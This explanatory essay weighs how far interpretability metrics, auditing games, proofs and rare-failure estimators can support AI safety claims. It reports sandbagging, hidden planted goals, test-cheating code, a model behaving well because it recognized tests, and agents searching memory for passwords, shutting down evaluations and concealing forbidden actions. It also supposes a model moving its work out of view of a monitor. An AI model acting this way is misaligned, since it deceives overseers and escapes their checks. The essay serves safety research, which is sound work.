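A combined score can be high even when its explanations are right about when a feature fires but wrong about its role. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, because of the text that followed where it fired. When they tested the full range of two-digit additions, they found that it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. On texts where every sum ending in 5 is of this kind, both labels predict the same activations and get the same score. Any instability in the weights also makes the score less stable. For example, Delisle and Tan describe how the most important features tend to differ between training runs.

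With these conditions stated, the number can support a claim such as "on these 200 addition prompts, the features and errors in the graphs have an influence-weighted explanation score of 0.75, with errors counted as zero". The claim doesn't extend to other prompts, even similar-looking ones. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing malware, writing the request in scrambled capitals and misspellings. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. On a plainly worded request, the same features might account for most of the influence.

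Averaging the combined score over different kinds of prompts again requires choosing weights. Suppose the score is 0.75 on addition, 0.60 on factual questions and 0.10 on disguised requests for malware. With equal weights, the mean is 0.48. If the developer instead weights the prompts by how often users send them, and 90% are addition, 9.9% factual questions and 0.1% disguised requests, the mean is 0.73. Improving the explanations enough to raise the score on disguised requests from 0.10 to a perfect 1.00 would then increase the mean by less than 0.001.

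## Rare behavior and claims that something is absent

Averages over ordinary text share this weakness, since even a huge error hardly changes the mean if it is rare enough. Suppose researchers run a model on activations predicted from its explanations, and the output matches the original except at one token in a million, where the loss is 10 nats higher (nats are the units of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). If that token originally had a probability of 0.5, its probability is now about 1 in 44,000, so the explanations have missed what the model does at that point. But the mean loss rises by only 0.00001 nats. If removing the activations would raise the mean loss by 1 nat, loss recovered is still 99.999%.

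The test texts may not include such a token. A random sample of a million tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 100,000 has about a 10% chance. Real replacements also raise the loss a little almost everywhere. If they raise it by 0.1 on average, the rare error makes up a ten-thousandth of the total increase. Researchers can report the largest error alongside the mean, but that helps only with tokens in the sample.

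### Finding none in a sample

Inspecting components instead of texts leads to a similar problem. Suppose someone reads 10,000 randomly chosen neurons of Llama-3.1-8B and none of them looks suspicious. If a share p of all neurons is suspicious, the chance of drawing none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the inspector reads 10,000 neurons, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or about 138 of the model's 458,752 neurons. To rule out even one suspicious neuron with 95% confidence, the inspector would have to read 95% of all the neurons, about 436,000.

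The calculation assumes that the inspector would recognize every suspicious neuron in the sample. If the inspector recognizes only a share r of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × r). The sample contains no information about r, but the bound would rise to about 275 neurons if r were one half and to about 1,376 if r were one tenth.

A harmful mechanism might use many neurons, which would make a sample more likely to include some of them. If it used 500, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 11 of them on average. But the mechanism could still go unnoticed, because each of the 11 could have an ordinary function that gives an inspector no reason to look further.

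### Listing every feature

Enumerative safety would avoid the sampling problem by listing every feature and checking that none is dangerous. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, an essay by another researcher who discussed it at length with Olah, makes the case for this approach. Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable code. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but people could understand it, and it would be faithful to the network. He thought researchers could produce it with enough effort, even if they had to inspect every neuron. A developer who found something dangerous before release could discard the model and try again.

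Olah also expected concepts inside models to become clearer as models improved, up to about human level, and then increasingly alien. Labor is a weaker objection now than it was then, because automated explanations are cheap. The harder problem is that a finished list would show the model is safe only if it included every feature, the labels were right, and any danger lay in single features rather than in their combination.

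All current dictionaries are incomplete because they leave part of a layer's variance unexplained. Rare features are especially likely to be missing, because including them does little to reduce a dictionary's training error. A feature active at one token in a billion appears about ten times in 10 billion tokens of training text, and if a situation never occurs in that text, there are no examples from which to learn its feature. A list of neurons can include every neuron, but it leaves out the attention layers.

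A label can be right almost all the time and still miss a rare behavior that matters. Suppose a feature responds to legal terms in 9,999 of every 10,000 texts that activate it, and to a secret trigger phrase in the remaining one. A test with 50 activating texts has a 0.5% chance of including the trigger, so the label "legal terms" would nearly always get an excellent score.

Even a complete list of neurons with perfect labels would not reveal a dangerous combination. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on rare failures, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model in which one neuron checks the name of the president and two others check other details. The model does something terrible only when all three fire. "Name of the president" is an accurate label for the first neuron, but it sounds harmless. Llama-3.1-8B has about 16 quadrillion possible groups of three neurons, too many to check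 one by one.

Winer makes the same point about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. A single neuron can't be deceptive, so an inspector who checked neurons one at a time would clear even a deceptive model. Winer wants to break models into simple pieces that can't work together towards a bad outcome. A model might even pursue a goal that no component represents. For example, a chess program can choose a move because a long search favors it, without any part of the program representing the reason.

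In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda explains why he no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He accepts that behavioral tests have deep flaws, but thinks interpretability has flaws that are just as deep, including superposition and the error in its best tools. The usual argument for interpretability is that an AI can fake its behavior more easily than its internal processing. But researchers who find no deceptive mechanism can't tell whether they missed one, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defense. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he no longer expects anyone to be able to argue that there are "not enough things I don't understand left to contain the deception".

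One reader of Nanda's post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest. This is a good idea in principle, because nobody would have to prove that the rest was harmless. But another reader knew of no explanation that accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it was meant to explain. A further reply pointed out that a dictionary's reconstruction can carry information that its labels don't describe, for example in the exact values of the activations.

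### Tests with a known answer

The recognition rate r has to come from cases where somebody knows the answer. Olah's team at OpenAI used a test called an auditing game, in which one researcher changes a network and another has to find the change using only interpretability tools. For example, the first researcher might make the network classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles.

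In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a large version for language models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An AI agent then investigated each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses matched the planted behavior.

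With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. A second AI wrote many different text openings, and the target model continued them. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in individual cases. On one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but three other tools reached 14 or 15.

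A correct label did not always lead to a correct conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder found directly relevant features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the cheating. An inspector with a complete list of features would face the same difficulty with many thousands of them.

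A newer tool did better in a different game. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with one hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors with the tool found the motive only 12 to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. None of these auditors could search the training data, which is how auditors had succeeded in earlier games. This makes the test more realistic, because a dangerous motive need not come from any particular set of documents.

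These rates show how little a failed search proves. Suppose a developer starts with a 10% chance that a model hides a dangerous behavior, and an auditor who never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the auditor would have found the behavior 58% of the time, the remaining chance is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 4.5%

With a success rate of 15%, it is 8.6%. Repeating the audit helps only to a limited extent, because some behaviors are consistently easy to find and others consistently hard. If every behavior had an independent 58% chance of being found in each run, two runs would miss 18% of them. If the auditor always found only the same 58% of behaviors, two runs would still miss 42%.

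*AuditBench* can't show how often auditors raise false alarms, because all of its models have a planted behavior. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests, and another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. The auditors flagged all three harmless models and one of the two that were hiding abilities, so the only model they cleared was one they should have flagged. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Five models and one team of auditors are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a reason not to treat "the auditors found nothing" as evidence until someone has tested the auditors on harmless models.

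Success rates also depend on how researchers plant the behavior. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate over all tools was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models the same harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. They matched the versions for how often the quirk appeared, but tools still revealed it much more easily in some versions than in others. Mixing the quirk into the model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards, often made it harder to find. So did training a second model on the outputs of the first.

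Artificial training can also make tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) examined a published set of models with hidden decision rules and found that the training had damaged their general abilities. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method. The logit lens, which reads activations as if they were next-token predictions, improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose abilities recovered most. Nobody knows which of these planted behaviors most resembles one that arises by accident, so a developer can't simply use a benchmark's success rate as r.

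In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behavior in models' responses to real users, rather than planting it, and tested its causes by editing the prompts. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because the function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30. An AI agent then had to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given edit would change the behavior. Access to dictionary features, natural language autoencoders or a third tool for reading activations did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier auditing games. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior but stated that one led to the other in only 0.6% of the cases where it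 did. Predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden motive, so this doesn't prove that the tools would fail in a real audit, but it does make their success on planted behaviors harder to rely on.

### Proofs built on explanations

A proof can cover every possible input, including those that no test would reach. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) used explanations of models to make such proofs shorter. The models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has a single attention head, no feed-forward part, and about 8,300 parameters. Over all 16.8 million possible inputs, 151 such models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

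The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It requires no understanding, but each additional number in the input would multiply the work by more than 64. A shorter proof uses the way the model works: it pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. With this explanation, checking a limited set of difficult cases is enough to cover all the others. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the proof assumes the value that would do the most harm. The result is a guaranteed lower bound b on the average score:

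b ≤ E[f(correct answer, model's output)]

where f is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Stronger use of the explanation makes the proof cheaper but the guarantee weaker:

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, runs every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| The model's division into separate paths | 95.3% | 34 million |
| The whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
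| The same, with a cheaper limit on errors in the attention scores | 31.6% | 2 million |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is not exact. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small remainder that looks like noise. In the real model, these remainders add little error when they combine. Without an explanation of why, a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination, and for this model the resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

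Suppose the correct answer leads by 50, and 100 unexplained terms each add or subtract 1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 10 and almost never reaches 50. But the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all 100 terms count against the correct answer, so it can't guarantee that the answer is correct. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. If so, the problem would be much worse in a language model with dozens of layers, each with its own unexplained remainder.

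*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to judge explanations, because a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound and a shorter proof. Judging explanations may be the most practical use of compact proofs for now. As a safety guarantee, even the 95.3% bound would allow errors on almost 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A proof about catastrophes would need a score f that is 0 only when a catastrophe occurs, so someone would first have to define "catastrophe" mathematically.

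### Estimating the chance of a rare failure

Gross and colleagues suggest that estimates for the typical case might avoid the problem of worst-case noise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is working on such estimates. Given a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a precise definition of a catastrophic output, the task is to estimate

p = P(M(x) is catastrophic), with x drawn from D

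when p is too small to measure by running the model. If a billion test runs produce no failure, the 3/n rule limits p to about three in a billion. At that rate, a model that answers ten billion requests could still fail 30 times.

The rate can also rise sharply when circumstances change. Hilton imagines a model that behaves perfectly until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but an intelligent model might detect inconsistencies in them. With a good estimator, testers wouldn't have to find an article that convinces the model. They could randomize the details they don't know, such as the president's name, so that a tiny fraction of the articles would be convincing. The estimator would then have to detect from the model's internals that a catastrophe is possible somewhere in that distribution.

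ARC tested several methods on language models with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. Each method had to estimate the probability that a particular token, such as "tree", would be the model's top prediction, which stood in for a catastrophe. The researchers used a billion runs to establish the true probability, which was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had only enough compute for about 100,000 runs.

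The most successful methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from another distribution q that makes the event more common and then corrects for the difference:

p = E_q[c(x) × D(x)/q(x)]

where c(x) is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose an event has a probability of one in ten million under D and one in 100 under q. In 100,000 runs, ordinary sampling would probably never produce it, while sampling from q would produce it about 1,000 times. If each of those cases has a weight of 1/100,000, the estimate comes out at one in ten million.

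ARC's best method based on internals splits the model's final activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second one. This turns 100,000 runs into 10 billion combinations, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently. The method did clearly better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. Hilton acknowledges that it uses only the last layer and that the importance sampling methods also use gradients from inside the model, so the results don't cleanly compare using internals with using behavior alone. He still expects methods that use internals to be necessary eventually, because finding an input that triggers a failure can be as hard as breaking a cryptographic code.

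By June 2026, ARC had moved to simpler networks and a more ambitious goal. ARC calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior, though Winer admits that the term has no clear definition yet. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any architecture, such an estimator can do at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. In Winer's view, one of the best results so far is an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made only of feed-forward layers. It estimates a network's average output over random inputs more efficiently than running the network on samples would.

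This is still far from a deployed language model. Training gives a model's weights a structure that random weights lack, and a dangerous mechanism would be part of that structure. ARC therefore hopes to detect structure as training adds it and pass it to the estimator. It also needs a precise definition of good behavior and a way to handle real text, which has no simple mathematical description. The plan's last step is to train the model until its estimated chance of catastrophe is acceptably low. This training would favor any change that lowered the estimate, including changes that exploited the estimator's errors, so the estimator would have to stay accurate even for a model optimized against it.

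## Writing and judging an assurance claim

An estimator like ARC's, if it worked, would give developers a probability, while the other summaries give them averages and percentages. None of these numbers is a reason to trust a model until someone connects it to a statement about safety that others, such as a regulator or the manager who approves a release, can rely on. That statement and its evidence make up an assurance claim. Engineers in safety-critical industries usually set out such claims in a safety case.

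### The parts of a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the usual definition of a safety case: a structured argument, with evidence behind it, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Safety cases began formally in Britain, and the car industry, health care and high-rise construction have since adopted them. An invented case for a language model might contain the following parts:

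| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | As a coding agent inside the company, this model will not sabotage safety research |
| Argument | Sabotage takes planning, and a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would notice the planning |
| Evidence | The monitor caught 46 of 50 planted attempts at sabotage |
| Assumptions | Real sabotage would resemble the planted attempts, and the model can't plan it without writing the plan down |

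A reviewer can accept the evidence and still reject the case, for example because the model may be able to plan without writing anything down. The evidence also has to apply to the environment stated in the case, so explanation scores measured on web text don't support a claim about a coding agent until someone shows that the explanations still hold when the agent is working. Developers have to keep a safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use, so they must measure the scores again if they train the model further.

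Interpretability already has a recognized place in safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types, has a category for mechanistic evidence, meaning evidence that explains a model's behavior. In 2024, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, sketched where interpretability might fit. Developers could use it only to detect misalignment, in which case a red team (people who try to defeat the system) or other evidence would have to show that the detector is accurate. They could also use it to remove misalignment. UK AISI expected the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, no matter how formal the safety case was.

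An aggregate number doesn't directly support the main claim, whether developers use interpretability to detect misalignment or to remove it. A claim about a detector needs a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. If the detector works by monitoring dictionary features, variance explained matters indirectly, because the detector can't monitor anything the dictionary leaves out. Developers who use interpretability for removal have to show that the misalignment is gone and not just invisible to their tools, and a high share of explained neurons is compatible with either.

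### What each summary can support

For each summary, the table lists the strongest claim the summary can support, the premise a safety case would still need, and a check that would detect a misleading value.

| Summary | Strongest claim | Missing premise | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component average or threshold share | A typical tested component has a description that predicts its activity on the tested texts | Untested components are similar, and the badly described ones matter little | Shuffle the explanations, then weight the scores by effect |
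| Variance explained | The dictionary reproduces this share of the layer's variation | The rest hardly affects the output, and people understand the features | Remove the first principal component and recompute |
| Loss recovered | The reconstruction keeps most of what the layer adds to average prediction | The average covers the behavior in question | Give the raw losses and a mean-value baseline, then run difficult tasks |
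| Explanation-based replacement | The descriptions can stand in for these components over the tested range of activations | Replacements that work singly also work together | Replace whole layers, including the inactive components |
| Circuit scores | These components produce most of this output on these prompts | Other prompts use the same components | Change the ablation method and look at the worst prompts |
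| Proof | The model meets this bound over the stated set of inputs | The formal score captures the harm | Search for a harmful output that the score counts as correct |
| Estimate of a rare failure | The failure rate on the stated inputs is about p | The estimator stays accurate on trained models and real inputs | Test it on planted failures with a known rate |

To interpret loss recovered, readers need the starting loss as well as the rise. Bushnaq pointed out in 2024 that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. On the simple scaling curve with an α of 0.05 and no floor, the first rise is equivalent to keeping 0.3% of the training compute, and the second to keeping 12%.

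### A claim about a hidden goal

Suppose a developer writes, "95% of the model's neurons are explained, so we would have seen a hidden goal." The model has 500,000 neurons, of which 100,000 were active too rarely to test. A pipeline described the other 400,000, and the developer tested a random 2,000 of these descriptions. Of those, 1,900 each let a judge tell passages that activate the neuron from random web text with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.7.

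The percentage is wrong because it applies only to the 400,000 testable neurons. About 380,000 neurons, or 76% of the total, have a description that would pass. The count also excludes the attention layers. "Explained" is too strong as well, because a description can separate a neuron's activating passages from random text without showing what the neuron adds to the output.

The bigger gap is in the word "so". To have seen a hidden goal, the developer needed the goal to be active on the texts used for the descriptions, and to depend on a neuron whose description passes. That description also had to mention the goal, and not just some harmless topic that usually accompanies it. Finally, someone had to read the description and realize what it meant. The chance of all this is

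P(seen) = P(active) × P(covered) × P(labeled) × P(noticed)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. With invented values of 0.5, 0.76, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.11. The 0.76 treats the goal as depending on one randomly chosen neuron, and coverage would be better if several neurons could each reveal it.

The developer's 95% affects only one of the four factors. Even if every neuron had a passing description, the chance of seeing the goal would rise only to 15%. If no component represents the goal, the chance is 0%. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of a hidden goal. If they take 95% as the chance that the developer would have seen it, their estimate falls to 0.6%. If they use 11% instead, it falls only to 9%.

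The evidence does support a claim about descriptions:

> Of the 400,000 neurons active often enough to test, about 95% (interval 94 to 96%) have a description that lets our judge distinguish their activating passages from random web text. We have no descriptions for the other 100,000 neurons or for the attention layers.

A claim about hidden goals needs an experiment on finding them. Suppose the developer's auditors practiced on models with planted goals. They found 12 of 20 goals that affected most of what a model did and 3 of 20 that appeared only in special situations, and they wrongly accused one of ten clean models. The developer could then write:

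> Our auditors spent two weeks looking for a hidden goal in this model and found none. In the same time, they found 12 of 20 planted goals that were active in most situations (interval 39 to 78%) and 3 of 20 that were active only in special situations (5 to 36%). If real goals are about as hard to find as planted ones, this is moderate evidence against a broad hidden goal and little evidence against a narrow one.

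This version leaves out the share of explained neurons. The auditors' success rate already reflects any help that figure may have given them.

Anthropic made a similar distinction in its February 2026 risk report. Interpretability researchers had spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought it "likely, though not certain" that this investigation would have caught coherent misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It did not think the investigation was likely to catch misalignment limited to contexts the researchers hadn't studied. Anthropic also acknowledged that interpretability can't yet give a comprehensive account of a model's goals and reasoning.

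Several exercises with planted problems informed this judgment, but most tested behavioral audits more than interpretability. An automated auditor identified 7 of 10 odd behaviors in an older model. In another exercise, a person working with an auditing agent flagged all three models trained to sabotage the company and neither of the two harmless ones, but nobody had trained the three to avoid detection. Only one major exercise used a model that Anthropic had worked hard to make difficult to catch. Anthropic believed its methods had improved since then, but it had not fully repeated the exercises with its newest tools or with copies of its most capable models. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 therefore rested partly on judgment, as the wording "likely, though not certain" suggests.

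### A reporting checklist

A reader can judge a number like the developer's 95% only with the details that went into it. For the invented model, a complete entry might look like this:

| Item | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Components and exclusions | 500,000 feed-forward neurons, 100,000 of them too rarely active to test; attention layers not covered |
| Inputs | Web text that the explainer never saw; no transcripts of the model working as an agent |
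| Score and judge model | Balanced accuracy on whole passages, cutoff 0.7 chosen in advance, with the judge's name and version |
| Baseline | 0.52 for the best rule that ignores the description, 0.50 with shuffled descriptions |
| Weights | Equal; the passing share is 81% when weighted by each neuron's effect on the loss, switched off singly |
| Interval | 94 to 96%, for sampling error only |
| Worst group | Last four layers, 84% (interval 79 to 88%) |
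| Joint replacement | Loss rises from 2.0 to 2.3 with one layer run on descriptions, and to 6.5 with all layers |

The last row weakens the developer's original claim most. With a loss of 6.5, the model would hardly produce coherent text, so the descriptions together leave out much of what it needs to do so, even though 95% of them passed individually. A developer who hasn't run this test should say so, because readers may otherwise assume that the descriptions would work together.

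The row on inputs is easy to overlook. testingthewaters raised the concern that web text may be a poor guide to unexpected situations, so the developer should also test texts from unusual situations and report those results separately.

It also helps if another team analyzes the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites an influential neuroscience study in which research groups given the same dataset and research question reached different results. A sampling interval doesn't include this kind of variation. If one team finds that 95% of the neurons pass and another finds 80%, that gap is more informative about the uncertainty than a sampling interval of two percentage points.

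### Training toward the metric

Developers can raise any of these numbers without understanding the model better, sometimes just by choosing the best result. Suppose an explainer writes 25 descriptions of a neuron, all with a true score of 0.50, and measurement adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of the 25 will score about 0.70 on average, but it will fall back to about 0.50 on fresh texts. Developers should therefore never report a score from the texts they used to choose the description.

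Training a dictionary to score well on the explanation metric changes which components there are to explain. The average score across components can rise because the dictionary splits easily described features into more components, or because it leaves difficult features in the reconstruction error. Reporting the reconstruction error alongside the average makes the second problem visible.

The greatest danger comes from training the model itself to have neurons with high scores. The model could then learn to move its less describable work to parts that the score doesn't cover, and so avoid the one measurement that people use to inspect it. For example, a model's neurons might have 70% of the effect on its output and a mean score of 0.60, while unscored attention layers have the other 30%. After training, the neurons might have a mean score of 0.90 but only 40% of the effect. If the attention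 layers count as zero, the weighted mean has fallen from 0.42 to 0.36, while the published score has risen from 0.60 to 0.90.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for Claude Mythos Preview, includes a section on "Goodharting" in its account of training. In the February report, Anthropic states that it did not directly train Opus 4.6 to get favorable results from the automated monitoring or code review that Anthropic relied on. But it had trained the model partly on rewards that other language models assigned on ordinary tasks, using different prompts.

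The same report describes a less obvious route. Early in training, Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some models in this chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning. A developer could thus pass on a habit of looking harmless to a model that never had the incentive. Anyone who keeps an interpretability score out of training should therefore also check whether the score influenced any model whose outputs became training data.

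Even if developers keep a score out of the training objective, they still select for it when they repeatedly change the training and keep whichever model scores best, though more slowly than by training on it directly. One protection is to reserve an audit with planted goals and never use its results to choose between models. If the explanation score rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while auditors still find the same share of planted goals, whatever raised the score has not made hidden goals easier to find.

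### What developers do now

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes a change of direction by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved measures such as loss recovered at a given sparsity, but it couldn't interpret the improvement. Perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be, or what reducing it would allow people to do.

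They now prefer proxy tasks, which are objective tests where success would be evidence of progress toward a real safety goal. They learned more from these tasks than from reconstruction. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few dictionary features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features also worked poorly for making models forget information.

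Their leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behavior 0% of the time on Anthropic's usual alignment tests, an unexpected drop. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behavior appeared about 8% of the time. The subtraction only partly corrected for the awareness, so 8% may not be the true rate either. Nanda stressed in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods. The researchers did not need to explain most of the model to discover that the 0% figure was wrong.

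Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a substantial shift over the preceding year. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behavior and monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

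One of Lindsey's two main reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other is that models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted, and they can study that without a complete list of its components.

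Anthropic's system cards, which document the testing of each new model, use internal evidence similarly. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of part of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists incidents in which the model searched the memory of running programs for passwords and shut down all users' evaluations when asked to end one. Features associated with concealment and strategic manipulation were active during these incidents. The June card for Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic adds that, according to its interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that it is crossing a line.

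This is evidence about particular episodes, and it is only as reliable as the label on each feature. A feature labeled "concealment" might also be active when a model reads about hiding something. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also warns that tools that put activations into words can fabricate the thoughts researchers are trying to monitor. The evidence is much stronger if changing a feature also changes the model's behavior.

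Reviews that include interpretability researchers can still miss important problems. Before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools, a team from alignment, interpretability and security had 24 hours to test it along about a dozen lines. *Section 4a*, another summary of the card, reports that the team found no coherent misaligned goals, but that the most concerning behaviors appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The finding may still have been correct, because a model can act recklessly without a hidden goal, but it would have been wrong to take it as a general sign of safety.

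### What frameworks, regulators and evaluators ask for

Nothing in developers' publications suggests that any safety framework, regulator or outside evaluator calls for an aggregate interpretability figure. The closest thing to a full safety case is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses misalignment in eight main claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of the training process, and the alignment assessment. None of the eight claims is about how much of the model people understand.

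Anthropic's overall rating has also changed for reasons that could leave an interpretability score of 95% unchanged. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly publish figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power, rather than explanation scores. Outside investigators have asked for access more than for scores. When METR, an independent evaluator, agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic gave it transcripts from beyond the period in question and let employees share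 confidential information with it.

All this evidence is indirect, and a requirement could exist without any sign of it in these documents. The rules also change quickly. By mid-2026, *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, which examines how companies support their safety claims, had to use version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A developer preparing a safety case should check the current text.

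If regulators did want a target for interpretability, they could choose one with a built-in comparison, which "explain 95% of neurons" lacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal of this kind. The company wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward program combined. It could check this by comparing what each side found, and in October it declared the goal met. A similar interpretability target might require auditors with internal tools to find more planted goals than equally skilled auditors without them.

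### The case for full understanding

The best argument for full understanding is still that a complete account of a model might reveal a dangerous mechanism that no one would have known to look for. Proxy tasks test for problems that somebody has already thought of, so success on today's tasks doesn't rebut this argument.

In a comment on the DeepMind post, one critic also questions whether researchers can plan important discoveries by their expected usefulness. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. The critic worries that a generation of safety researchers will settle for small improvements without knowing what they have given up. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes from such improvements, and that they could reduce the risks considerably. *The Pragmatic Interpretability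 Trap* argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, rather than mix the two approaches.

The practical obstacles may also be smaller than they seemed in 2025, when Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Cammarata argues in an essay that researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running experiments at a scale that people never could. The Information reports in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work while the company discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it. That interest could bring Cammarata's approach the resources for a proper test, though it isn't evidence that he is right.

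Nanda and his colleagues don't rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering could succeed with more time and investment, and they don't want everyone to stop working on it. They chose their own direction based on where their team can do the most good. Given the incidents of 2026, it is reasonable for developers to focus most of their interpretability work on problems they already have. But developers would lose something if nobody kept working on ambitious reverse-engineering, especially since models increasingly reason without writing anything down.

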